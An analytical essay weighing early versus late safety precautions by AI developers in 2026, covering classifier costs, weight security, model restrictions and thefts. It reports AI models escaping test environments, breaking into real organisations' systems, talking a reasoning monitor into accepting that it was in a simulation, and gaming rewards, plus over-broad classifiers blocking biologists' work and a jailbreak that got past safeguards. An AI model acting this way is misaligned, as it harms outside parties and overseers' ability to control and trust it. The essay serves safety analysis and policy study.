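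Exemptions also need planning, as the related select agent programme shows. Making the COVID-19 virus a select agent during the pandemic could have slowed testing and the development of treatments, because laboratories would have faced registration and vetting rules and a duty to report every positive patient sample. The law allowed emergency exemptions for at most 60 days, far too short for a pandemic, so the CDC left the virus off the list entirely. An AI developer could decide in advance which work may continue under tighter security, such as repairing a flaw in a safeguard, so that it does not have to either stop all work or leave security unchanged.

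The record strongly supports setting an end date for a pause, or at least a date by which someone must justify continuing it. Officials tied the 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension to policies they had not yet written, and both lasted more than a year. With a fixed date, a pause could expire while the hazard remains. A developer could avoid this by letting the responsible executive extend the pause for a limited time and publish the reasons. Neither American pause worked this way, so the benefit of such a rule is an inference.

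Finally, someone should record the losses from a pause while it is happening. HHS could say what happened to two of the 21 projects from 2014 because they later came up for review. A fuller record would have listed each delayed experiment, what its scientists did instead, and whether they ever returned to it. An AI developer could easily keep such a log, since it knows which training runs and research tasks it has postponed. It could then use measured losses the next time it applied the break-even rule.

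## What early and late escalation have cost AI developers

AI developers have published some of the figures such a log would contain, but mostly for safeguards on users. They have published far less about what it costs to protect the weights or how often that protection fails.

### Classifiers

The best-measured precaution is Anthropic's use of classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

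*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 conversations picked at random from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous one. If the previous design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. It uses a simple detector, called a probe, that reads signals the main model already computes while it writes, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic, where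 it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries, but the new design accounts for only part of that drop, because a later version of the old design already refused only 0.073%. Still, a classifier that looks for a narrow range of weapons material now refuses few queries.

Safeguards disrupt more legitimate use when a developer cannot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones this precisely. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered cyber attacks and most of biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, a weaker model answers it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct interventions and mistakes. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of setting off a classifier, about 1%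 of 20-query sessions would be affected.

People with biology questions bore much of the burden. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. By Anthropic's later standard, about six in seven of the diversions had been unnecessary. Professional biologists still could not use the model for research or drug development.

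*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post on the launch, called the safeguards overeager and "not especially precise". Anthropic had made them broad on purpose because it estimated that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. It chose to inconvenience biologists rather than make every customer wait. That was reasonable because Anthropic could correct the classifiers after launch, and it did so within two months.

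### Security for the weights

The cost of protecting weights is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity.

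About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers were away for three months, the drive took about 38 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers' time or the effect of delaying products.

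Anthropic did not say how much it spent or how much the new controls slow research. The slowdown could matter more than the initial work, because it lasts as long as the controls do. A researcher may have to wait for a colleague to approve access, or may drop an experiment that requires reading the weights directly. Anthropic's staff must give a reason for each access request, so the company could measure waiting times from its request records. It would have to ask researchers about experiments they dropped without requesting access.

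The time developers lost against rivals is also hard to estimate. The lengths of some delays are public, but a delay sets a developer back by less than its full length if other research continues, as it did during Anthropic's pretraining delay. The companies have not published estimates of the customers or revenue they lost.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most prominent early precaution in 2026 was its decision on 7 April not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic said the model was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

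Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber tests and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some comparisons had made the two models look equal because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others used tests that both models had nearly mastered, which left little room for a difference to show.

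The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the increase may be partly due to more searching. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that developers had already scanned with other AI tools.

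Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain. Epoch AI expected that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

The restriction on models of this class ended on 9 June, nine weeks after it began, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how soon this came after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic still limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to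 approved organisations.

On this evidence, the restriction was proportionate. It lasted nine weeks, less than the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the model's lead. Defenders used the time to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic had said in April that safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse would allow a wider release. The American pauses on gain-of-function research lacked such a clear condition and lasted far longer. The release of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that the restriction was unnecessary, because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploiting flaws.

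The case would be weaker if Mythos Preview's main contribution had been finding flaws, since attackers could already do much of that with other models. Ordinary customers also went without a very capable model for nine weeks, and nobody has estimated what they lost.

### The export controls of June 2026

A second restriction, imposed by the US government, looks more like an over-reaction. Three days after Fable 5's release, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

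According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers almost no new capability.

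Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. But the government lifted the controls, and researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often.

Officials could have avoided most of the disruption by first checking whether weaker models could do the same thing. Supporters of waiting for evidence recommend this marginal-risk test, and it is quick to run for a reported jailbreak. The government had reason to hurry if it feared that attackers were about to use the technique, but a short deadline for the comparison would have limited the damage from a false alarm.

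### Known thefts and intrusions

The harm from raising security too late should appear in the record of thefts. Known cases involve three kinds of loss, and strong protection for weights would affect each very differently.

The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited are still almost the only publicly known leaks or thefts of model weights. Both came from people the companies had given copies to, so better defences against hackers would not have prevented them.

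Thefts of trade secrets have a longer record. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The public learned of the breach from press reports more than a year later. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres, and a jury convicted the engineer in January 2026. Neither case involved the theft of a model, but such information can help a rival build or run one.

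Account data is a more ordinary target. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had breached Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, and taken the names and email addresses of some users of OpenAI's developer platform. Such a theft harms customers' privacy but reveals little about how well a developer guards its weights.

There is no public estimate of the harm from any stolen model, but the timing of Anthropic's security drive is evidence that it escalated late. The company was already training Mythos Preview in February 2026, when it undid three days of training because the model was gaming its rewards. The drive began in April, after Anthropic had decided that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses" and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. ASL-3 controls had been in place since 2025, but the stronger controls came after the weights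 existed. No one is publicly known to have exploited the gap.

### Models that left their test environments

The clearest failures of 2026 involved models getting out of test environments. Developers test a model's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards turned off, so they rely on isolation to keep it away from real systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

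The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The break-ins used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything.

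The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the failure was in controlling the model's behaviour, not in isolating it. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own, from January, that the July search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

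It also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had attributed them mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thought the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous.

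These incidents exposed no weights, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure, but they were still under-reactions. Developers had recognised the hazard and chosen the right precaution, isolation, but nobody had checked that it worked. The SARS infections in Beijing probably began with a similar mistake, when staff assumed without testing that a treatment had killed the virus. A stricter capability threshold would not have helped much, because the January case involved an early version of a model weaker than Mythos. A rule that staff verify the isolation before every test would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases.

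### What developers changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some was waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some work without stopping altogether.

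Before restarting its tests, Anthropic added a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers who are given unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now accept similar rules. Their test environments should have no internet access by default, and they should confirm this before each evaluation. They must also tell the model which systems it may attack and monitor it as it works.

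Anthropic later tested its monitors on records of the incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Developers therefore need some checks that do not depend on the model's account, such as a record of its network traffic.

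Most of these measures would have taken little effort to adopt earlier. Checking a network connection is quick compared with pausing training for weeks. Anthropic did not estimate the cost of the pause or of the damage to the organisations its models entered, so an exact comparison is impossible.

### What an attacker can get without stealing weights

Early weight security is worth less if attackers can soon get a similar model legally, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, was one of the weaker models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit, so an attacker has no reason to steal a model for tasks like that one.

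Another route is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. It can send the stronger model millions of questions and train its own to give similar answers, without access to the original weights. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts by developers in authoritarian countries to copy Claude this way. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for such attempts and sends the requests to a weaker model.

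Even perfect security for the weights would not stop distillation, because distillation uses the outputs that the developer sells. Restricting access helps protect a model's abilities, since a model available to 150 approved organisations is much harder to distil than one available to everyone. Distillation is also less useful than theft to someone who wants the most dangerous abilities, because a thief gets the whole model at once. A distilled copy is imperfect, takes time and computing power to train, and cannot learn directly from answers that the classifiers withhold.

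Supporters of early security can reply that a delay of a few months matters most for frontier models. In cybersecurity, defenders use that time to repair software. If, to use invented numbers, they fix half of the remaining serious flaws every two months, an eighth are left after six months. An attacker who steals a model on the first day would then find eight times as many openings as one who waits six months for a free equivalent.

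A head start could also be valuable in AI research, where a model can help build its successor. A rival that stole the newest model could use it to speed up its own research.

The argument that securing model weights gains time for defense is weaker for biological weapons. The human body can't be patched like software, so a delay helps only if governments and companies use it to screen DNA orders, stockpile treatments or improve disease surveillance. Developers who make this argument should therefore say what they expect others to do with the time.

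### Which mistake has been more common

Whether developers have acted too early or too late depends on the kind of protection. Safeguards on users have mostly been too broad at first, as with Fable 5's biology classifiers and OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but developers could measure those mistakes and correct them within months. Developers have mostly taken too few precautions when testing models, and outside organisations suffered some of the resulting harm. They have tended to strengthen security against theft after the model they needed to protect already existed, but without confirmed thefts it is impossible to say how much harm the delay has caused.

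Model weights may have been stolen without the public hearing about it. If each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that the public had heard of none of three thefts would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The true chance of disclosure is unknown. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion private for more than a year, and a developer may not know that someone has copied its weights.

The 2026 incidents show more clearly how much can stay hidden. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only because OpenAI had published one, and it found one that was already six months old. Until July, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of none. Companies that disclose more may also look less safe than those that never search, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare developers.

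Published figures on the drawbacks of caution are selective too. Anthropic announced that it had cut diversions of biology requests by 85% but did not say how many harmless requests it had blocked. Developers could publish error rates on a fixed sample of ordinary requests, chosen by someone outside the company, so that people could compare models and track changes.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic staff may share confidential information with it. A similar arrangement for theft would let an outside investigator examine access logs, count attempted and successful intrusions, and publish the totals without revealing details that would help an attacker.
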